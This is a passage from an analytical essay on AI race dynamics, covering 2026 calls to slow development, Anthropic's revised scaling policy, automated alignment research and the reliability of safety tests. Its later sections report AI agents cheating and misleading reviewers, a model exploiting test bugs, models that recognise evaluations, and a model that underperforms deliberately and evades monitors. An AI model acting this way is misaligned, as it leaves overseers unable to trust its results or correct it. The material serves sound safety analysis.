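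In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Axios applied that label to the AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The two-player game is a trust dilemma at hazards of 30 and 15 percent and a prisoner's dilemma at 8 percent. Partial progress on alignment can therefore turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, which is a serious problem for the conclusion of *The Manhattan Trap*.

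The risk of war may prevent that change, because better alignment does not reduce it. Suppose racing carries an 8 percent chance of losing control and, separately, a 5 percent chance of an equally bad war. The combined risk is about 13 percent. In the two-player game, racing against a waiting rival is worthwhile only if the combined risk is below 10 percent, so both sides would still prefer to wait.

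Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state races despite the danger. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned with national survival will therefore go ahead.

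A small change to this example produces the argument about partial confidence. If the American risk of losing control were 30 percent, the government would wait, because that risk is higher than the 20 percent chance of a Chinese superintelligence. A technique that cut the risk to 10 percent would make it race. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent would make it wait again.

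Such an agreement would need inspections. States often reject arms control because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be an exception, because a project would need enormous datacenters that satellites could see, and inspectors could distinguish it from most civilian AI. They acknowledge that verification would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

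Commercial AI development has since made the distinction less clear. Companies are automating AI research with the same general-purpose systems they sell to customers, so a dangerous project might grow out of ordinary business. Satellite images can show how many datacenters there are, but not what the computers inside are being used for.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

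The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down if they needed to, but did not ask for a pause. They said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. People in a trust dilemma would probably say the same, though signing a letter requires little sacrifice.

The signatories had different views. The Decoder, in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, quoted comments that some published with their names. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

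Amodei's own call for a slowdown in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), went further. He based it on AI's growing role in building its successors and on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

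He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked AI progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
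- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Current models do show such behavior, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If so, waiting is worth more than it is in the two-player game, because it lowers the hazard for whoever builds the next system.

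His follow-up essay in November outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still rejected a halt to AI development because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expected great benefits from the technology, and believed that companies could build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

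That remark is relevant to partial confidence because it makes the belief that some form of safety can work one of the conditions for continuing to build. The belief may be correct, but strengthening it without justification would remove a reason to stop.

Critics objected to the plan and to who proposed it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considered Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He argued that its attempt to lead by example encourages other companies to copy those standards and to race toward superintelligence.

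The US might lose less by slowing down than opponents of a slowdown fear. The two-player game assumes that a side is sure to lose if it waits while its rival races. America's lead over China in research is only a few months, but Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that America's most important advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power.

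Chinese companies also train on the outputs of American models, and may steal the models themselves. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, infer that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

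Even a modest chance of winning from behind can remove the incentive to move first. Suppose a side that waits while its rival races still wins a quarter of the time, provided there is no catastrophe. At a hazard of 8 percent, racing alone is then worth 0.37 instead of 0.60, which is less than the 0.50 from waiting together. The alignment technique that started a race in the original game would therefore no longer start one.

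But the estimates support this assumption only for the United States. China has far less computing power and would have little hope of winning if it waited while the United States raced. The United States could therefore still be tempted to race, even if it could wait without giving up its own chance of winning.

### Whether governments fear losing control

The danger from partial confidence depends on governments fearing a loss of control, and the public evidence from Washington suggests that this fear is weak. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Before his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, he said of AI policy, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and claimed that China agreed (AFP, in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for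 AI incidents*, 2026).

Other American officials have taken the danger more seriously. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the summit that the two governments had discussed a formal channel for communicating about AI risks, including uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) also notes that Trump opposed new rules that might slow AI development but said the authorities could intervene if necessary.

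Xi sounded more cautious, saying at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", Khaleej Times reported. But China's state press reacted with hostility to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Alberto's blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times* as calling it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

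Some influential people in China may be unworried about superintelligence because they do not expect it soon. Delaney writes that influential people there are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to it. A government with that view might hold back from an all-out race. A breakthrough in alignment would have little effect on that decision, though a breakthrough in capabilities might have much more.

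The summit ended on 25 September with an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November, a date that the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) linked to a meeting the two presidents were expected to hold in Shenzhen. The White House did not say which agencies would run the channel or which incidents they would report, according to Arab48.

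Both governments evidently think that an AI accident is possible and that a misunderstanding about one could be dangerous. But the channel does not require either of them to slow down, so agreeing to it does not show that they are afraid enough to make a sacrifice. Their public statements are not conclusive either, because Trump may have wanted to reassure investors and Xi had reason to appear responsible.

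The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify them. Doing this would give each of the two governments more reason to believe that the other was waiting. *The Manhattan Trap* identifies that belief as the main thing a trust dilemma requires.

On the evidence so far, fear of losing control restrains some people inside AI companies more than it restrains either government. If so, a partly successful alignment technique would mostly make an existing race safer. A serious accident could frighten both governments into stopping the race, and they would then have to decide how much safety was enough to start again.

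## The case for moving first with partial safety

Some people who take loss of control seriously still want to build advanced AI before anyone less careful does. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes them, calls their position "Race to superintelligence safely". They typically think superintelligence is inevitable and would rather their own side built it. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* also describes humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". If that is right, a developer that stops only leaves the technology for someone else to build.

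Supporters of moving first argue that partial confidence can be enough, because the alternative to an imperfect project is a worse one. They argue that a careful leader can use its lead to work on safety, that today's imperfectly aligned systems can help align stronger ones, and that waiting has downsides too. Any one of these arguments can fail even if the others hold.

### The argument from the lead

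Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that predicted AGI as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, quotes his claim that "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

In the chapter summaries reproduced on BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness* page, Aschenbrenner calls reliable control of much smarter AI an unsolved but solvable problem and warns that failure could easily be catastrophic. He wanted a lead partly to have more time to work on this problem. One of the essay's headings, listed on an Aalborg University course page, reads "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, far more than a lead of one or two months.

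In October 2024, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would get ahead in powerful AI and limit its rivals' access to chips. His main concern there was keeping democracies stronger than autocracies. Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests.

Anthropic later applied similar reasoning to a single company. In 2023 it had introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

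In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would end up deciding how fast AI advances, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy still promises delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defines these as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

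- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **Every competitor is careful.** Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument themselves. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

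If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but "will not necessarily delay". It makes no promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, where the old pledge would have put it at the greatest disadvantage.

Anthropic has since softened this a little. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps both conditions, but the company says there that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

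The change had other causes besides competition. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and no company could achieve some of the safeguards alone. A RAND report that Anthropic cites judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

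The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, points to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could lead to very costly safeguards or a halt. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for automating AI research.

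Williams and Freund decided that an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without becoming more open about their risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was less forgiving and treated the change as abandoning many earlier commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version, replied in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he conceded that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In a comment on the post, one critic said Anthropic employees had told him to treat the policy as an explicit commitment.

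### Whether a leader would spend its lead

A leader that cares about safety has good reason to use spare time for it, but its lead may be too short. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, even a winner that uses its whole lead for precautions can face a high risk of disaster.

Anthropic's conditions have the same limitation. Suppose the company is nine months ahead and would no longer consider a three-month lead significant. It has then promised to delay for at most six months if its rivals keep going. If the safety work takes a year, Anthropic could resume with half of it unfinished and most of its lead gone.

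Anthropic's promise to delay also does not apply if the company suspects it is ahead but lacks "clear evidence." In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, a promise to wait if others wait can be enough to prevent a race. Anthropic has made a promise of this kind, but the company would no longer have to delay if it believed that even one competitor was careless.

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also mean different leads. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, while Anthropic's condition is about its own lead over every other developer. America could be a year ahead of China while its leading companies were only weeks apart. None of those companies could use the national lead to work on safety without falling behind the others, unless they all slowed down together. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down suggests he sees this problem too.

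A careful company might make the race more dangerous by staying in it. Suppose its AI would have an 8 percent chance of causing a disaster, a careless rival's would have a 30 percent chance, and only the winner's AI poses a danger. If the careful company stops, the risk is 30 percent. If it continues and has an even chance of winning, the risk is 19 percent. But competition may also leave both companies less time for safety work. If that added 11 percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk would return to 30 percent, and the careful company would not have reduced the danger by competing.

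The argument from the lead is therefore strongest for a company that is well ahead and whose rivals would race just as hard if it dropped out. In a close race, the argument may justify continuing even though the company would have no time for the safety work that was supposed to be its reason for racing.

### Using today's AI to align stronger AI

Nobody yet knows how to align an AI much smarter than people, but a developer may not need to know before it starts. It could align today's systems well enough to trust them with alignment research, use them to align slightly stronger systems, and repeat. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that already help to build their successors could also help to align them. Anthropic has reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one part of the problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's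 supervision.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the idea on ten kinds of misbehavior that researchers already know how to measure.

| Failure | What the AI does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in the material it is processing |
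| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
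| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Four other agents first surveyed the research for them. Each of the five would propose a training method, write a short paper about it, and use it to train a small, openly available model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read and build on each other's work.

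The agents were not allowed to copy behavior from a stronger model or to use benchmark questions as training data. Another copy of Claude checked their code before it ran. A method also failed if it made the trained model significantly worse at college-level knowledge, math or following instructions.

On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the percentage by which a method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They combined these percentages with a geometric mean, which is low if a method makes little progress on any one benchmark. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80 percent of one gap and 5 percent of the other would score 20 percent, although the ordinary average is 42.5 percent.

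For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced nearly all the failures in longer conversations where an automated auditor, Petri, tried to provoke bad behavior. But methods that the agents developed against only one benchmark did not carry over to others.

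For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They averaged two and a half years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent.

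The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better with more time and resources. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans were paid $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so a lack of human ideas did not seem to be holding the agents back.

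### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Most of these experiments used a strong AI to fix weak ones, but developers will eventually need the reverse. So Chen and colleagues also asked a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align an early version of Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

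That is encouraging, but the two models were close in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The early version of Opus had already received some alignment training. Sonnet was also trying to improve the model's results in Petri audits, the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The experiment does not show that a model could align a successor far more capable than itself.

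Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from cheating. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might manipulate the scoring itself.

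A harder problem is that some alignment research has no benchmark to score it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that such research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if the agents doing it are honest. Developers would then wrongly believe that a new system was aligned. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work, and they did not test whether their fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

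Small errors would matter more if each generation of AI had to align the next. If each step had a 95 percent chance of success and one failure ruined everything after it, ten steps in a row would succeed only about 60 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of completing all ten, developers would need about a 99 percent chance at each step. People might improve these odds by correcting some failures, but only those they notice.

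Alignment work must also keep pace with capabilities. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. But some dangerous behavior may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and experiments on it would take much longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find restraint easier when safety research moves faster relative to their own top speed, so AI that doubled both speeds would not make restraint easier.

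### Acting while the threat is small

The plan to align AI one generation at a time resembles the argument about leaky shields, because in both cases imperfect protection is enough if its owner acts while the threat is small. A missile shield that would fail against a full attack can stop the weakened retaliation that follows a first strike. Similarly, alignment methods that would fail on a superintelligence may work on a system only slightly better than today's.

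But a first strike reduces the threat by destroying missiles. Early AI systems are less dangerous because they are weak, and the plan is to build stronger ones. A shield has to work against one retaliation, while alignment methods would have to improve with every generation of AI for as long as developers kept building stronger systems.

The plan also does not require anyone to race. A developer that has stopped building stronger models can still use its existing ones for alignment work, and Chen and colleagues' experiments needed no model more capable than Opus 4.8. Their results support pausing to use today's AI on safety at least as strongly as they support hurrying to build its successor. To argue from them for moving first, one also has to believe that the downsides of a pause would be too great.

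### The costs of waiting

Waiting also delays the good that AI could do. Losey (2024), in *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, describes Amodei's hope that AI might compress a century of medical progress into a decade, cure depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, and reduce poverty. At that pace, a year's delay would postpone ten years' worth of medical progress, and some patients would die before it arrived.

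Whether that justifies taking a risk depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year unless a catastrophe ended them, and that building it now carries a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts that risk to 29 percent for someone who counts the next 100 years of benefits, or to about 26 percent for someone who counts 20. A person who expects to live five more years and thinks only of themselves should wait only if the risk falls to about 12 percent.

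This calculation favors going ahead, because it counts only the lost benefits of AI as the harm from a catastrophe and leaves out the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived on without AI. Even so, anyone with a long time horizon should accept a year's delay for a small gain in safety. A delay that brings no gain only postpones the benefits, so the case for waiting depends on what researchers would do with the time.

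Waiting might also let a rival catch up. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner feared that if China reached superintelligence first, it could create a stable totalitarian order worldwide. Someone who considers that as bad as a catastrophe will accept a substantial risk to prevent it. But the danger of falling behind may be smaller than he thought, since America has far more computing power and Chinese companies partly follow American work.

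Racing might not preserve the lead either. Aschenbrenner himself warned that American safety efforts would be mostly irrelevant if others stole an AGI's weights, and he thought the leading companies treated security as an afterthought. A country that builds faster than it can protect its work may give its rivals a better model to steal. Better security would make both racing and waiting less risky, because a country that kept its lead could slow down and still be ahead.

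More immediately, a company that stopped alone would lose customers to its competitors and, Anthropic argues, its ability to do safety research. But it would lose only part of that ability. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly trained small models that anyone can download, so a company that kept its existing AI could continue much of this work. It could not study failures that appear only in more capable systems unless the developers that had kept going gave it access to them.

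## Overstated confidence and who acts on it

Governments and companies can only estimate the hazard, *h*. In the two-player game, underestimating it can start a race that neither side would have wanted had it known the true figure.

### One mistaken side is enough

Suppose the true hazard is 30 percent, but both sides believe it is 8 percent because of flattering test results. Each expects a payoff of 0.14 if both race, but the true expected payoff is −0.85, compared with 0.50 if both wait. Overstated confidence gives them the same incentive to race as a real safety improvement would, but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent instead of cutting it to 8.

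The outcome is the same if only one side is mistaken. That side races no matter what it expects its rival to do. The other side knows the true hazard but races too, because racing gets it −0.85 and waiting would get it −1.20. Knowing the true hazard helps only if it can persuade its rival.

Excessive pessimism prevents a race only if both sides share it, so one side's pessimism does not cancel out the other's optimism. If the hazard is 8 percent and one side believes it is 30 percent, the better-informed side races and the pessimist reluctantly joins in. If both sides are pessimistic enough to avoid a race, each gets 0.50 instead of 0.14, though the game makes pessimism look better than it is because it leaves out the medical and economic benefits that waiting would delay.

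Smaller mistakes make a truce more fragile. A side that estimates a 30 percent hazard at 15 percent will still wait if it trusts its rival to wait. But it will race once it sees a 37 percent chance that its rival will race. With the correct estimate, it would race only at 74 percent.

### The unilateralist's curse

The more actors who could start a race, the more likely it is that one of them has badly underestimated the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everyone.

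The most optimistic country decides the matter, even if the twenty estimates are right on average and every government wants what is best for the world. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

The same reasoning applies to AI if any one developer or state can start a race. Suppose again that the true hazard is 30 percent and that each actor races if it estimates the hazard at below 10 percent. The estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between 15 and 45 percent. Each actor then has a 9 percent chance of racing. The chance that at least one races is 38 percent with five actors and 62 percent with ten.

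In this example, a typical actor that races believes the hazard is about 5 percent, a sixth of its true value. It will probably also take too few precautions for the real danger, an effect the example does not count.

The curse changes the effect of a partial safety improvement. The next table covers five actors and varies only the true hazard. Like the two-player game, it assumes that the hazard doesn't depend on how many of them race.

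| True hazard | A given actor races | At least one of five races | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 11% | 4% |
| 30% | 9% | 38% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% | 77% | 15% |
| 10% | 50% | 97% | 10% |
| 5% | 63% | 99% | 5% |

A technique that cuts the true hazard from 30 to 20 percent raises the probability of catastrophe from 11 to 15 percent. None of the five actors would knowingly race at 20 percent, but the lower hazard is closer to their threshold, so a smaller mistake can lead one of them to race. In the original game, a safety improvement was dangerous only if it took the hazard below 10 percent, but when actors make mistakes, an improvement can be dangerous even if the hazard stays well above that.

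Better measurement makes racing less likely. If the hazard stays at 30 percent and the standard deviation of the errors falls from 15 points to 10, there is an 11 percent chance that at least one of the five races, down from 38 percent.

These figures assume that the actors make independent mistakes, but AI developers read much of the same research and run similar tests. If all five relied on exactly the same evidence, they would all make the same mistake, and the chance of a race would be 9 percent regardless of the number of actors. If shared evidence accounted for half of the variation in their errors, the chance would be about 27 percent.

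Shared evidence makes a mistaken race less likely in this example, but when it does mislead the actors, it misleads them all, so nobody is left to object. Shared evidence can also be biased. If the standard tests made a 30 percent hazard look like 20 percent on average, and each actor added its own independent error, the chance that at least one of five raced would be 77 percent.

### Deferring to the group

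Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Actors can pool their evidence before deciding. An actor that cannot consult the others can ask what it would mean to be the only one in favor, and demand a wider margin of safety. A group can also agree to follow a common decision even if some members privately disagree with it. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines.

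In the AI example, if the five actors decided by majority vote, they would start a race less than 1 percent of the time. If they acted on the average of their estimates, they would start one about 0.1 percent of the time. That figure would rise to about 4 percent if half the variation in their errors came from shared evidence.

Rivals would find this harder than microbiologists did. A government that wants its rival to wait has a reason to exaggerate the hazard, so the rival has a reason to discount its warnings. China's state press responded in much the same way to Amodei's call for a slowdown.

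A vote can also exclude people who judged the project a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors cannot undertake a project precisely because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. Companies at the frontier of AI may likewise be more optimistic, as a group, than researchers who decided not to build it. An agreement to wait is open to the curse in reverse if it holds only when everyone joins, because the member with the lowest opinion of it can then block it.

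Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favor deference, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. For example, Daniel Ellsberg revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going by leaking the Pentagon Papers, which most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have done. But Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that past societies may have discouraged dissent so strongly that a little more of it did them good. History is also a poor guide to a mistake that nobody would survive.

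### When a rival overestimates a developer's confidence

A race can begin even if everyone judges the hazard correctly. Suppose two governments both put it at 30 percent, but each wrongly suspects that the other has convinced itself the hazard is only 8 percent. Each then expects the other to race. Once each puts the probability of that above 74 percent, both race in self-defense, and each gets −0.85.

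A government in this position might prefer sabotage to racing. Suppose retaliation and other harm from sabotage lower the government's payoff by 0.3, and sabotage has an even chance of stopping a rival's project and returning both sides to waiting. If it fails, the government is left waiting while its rival races. Sabotage is then better than simply waiting once the government sees about a 35 percent chance that its rival will race. With these invented numbers, that is about half the probability needed to justify racing.

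The missile debate had a version of this problem, since an untestable shield could frighten the country without one even if its owner had little faith in it. The atomic bomb is a closer parallel. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium fission could produce an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell no one. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which by their account started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

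Uncertainty about what AI systems can do may feed the same kind of fear. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, based on how long a person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by exploiting bugs in the tests or using methods that the task did not allow.

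According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model's result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement, but a rival's military planners might well use the larger one. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

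Public statements about safety therefore have two audiences. A company that announces great confidence in its alignment work may reassure customers while convincing a foreign government that the company is about to race ahead. Publishing its doubts could have the opposite effect, if the government believes them.

### Tests that models can recognize

An alignment test is informative only if the AI behaves in the test as it would in real use. Evidence has accumulated since 2025 that models can often tell tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its test runs. Anthropic reported that the rate at which a later model, Sonnet 4.5, voiced suspicion that it was being tested rose from 20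 to 80 percent during training.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) summarized those results and measured the ability more directly. They collected 413 records of AI systems taking tests and 333 of AI systems in ordinary use, including chats and coding sessions. They asked 12 models questions about each record to see whether the models could tell if it came from a test. Since a question that works well on one model can fail on another, they chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20.

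The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

The models may have relied partly on cues that had little to do with testing. Li and colleagues found that all the models they checked were more likely to judge a record as real use if a Claude model had produced it. Which model produced the record explained about 11 percent of the variation in their judgments, and the final scores include a correction for this.

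The study also measured only whether models can recognize a test when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or change their behavior because of the answer. Other experiments suggest that their behavior does change. When researchers altered the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness, models acted differently in safety tests.

Developers cannot rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple statistical probes of six models' internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's admission that the model voiced its awareness less than its predecessor did, but could often recognize tests without saying so. Anthropic's measurements for Opus 4.8 conflicted, according to his *Claude Opus 4.8*. For the more powerful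 Mythos 5, Anthropic again described evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

An example shows how much this can distort an estimate of the hazard. Suppose a new system has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. A safe system passes an alignment test 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous one passes 10 percent of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 4 percent.

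Now suppose that a dangerous system recognizes the test 80 percent of the time and always behaves well when it does. It then passes 82 percent of the time, and a pass lowers the chance that the system is dangerous only from 30 to 27 percent. A developer that overlooked this would believe the risk was well below the 10 percent threshold when it was still far above it. Running more tests of the same kind would not help much, because a system that recognizes one of them will probably recognize the others.

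Evaluation awareness can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may also misbehave in a test because it realizes that its actions have no real consequences. Either way, the test result is unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

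### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers can also find evidence in a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts or answers. People and automated monitors can read these notes for signs of bad intentions. Monitorability is the degree to which such reading reveals misbehavior. It fell in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" in the model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

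OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When pushed to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on some sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in its chain of thought.

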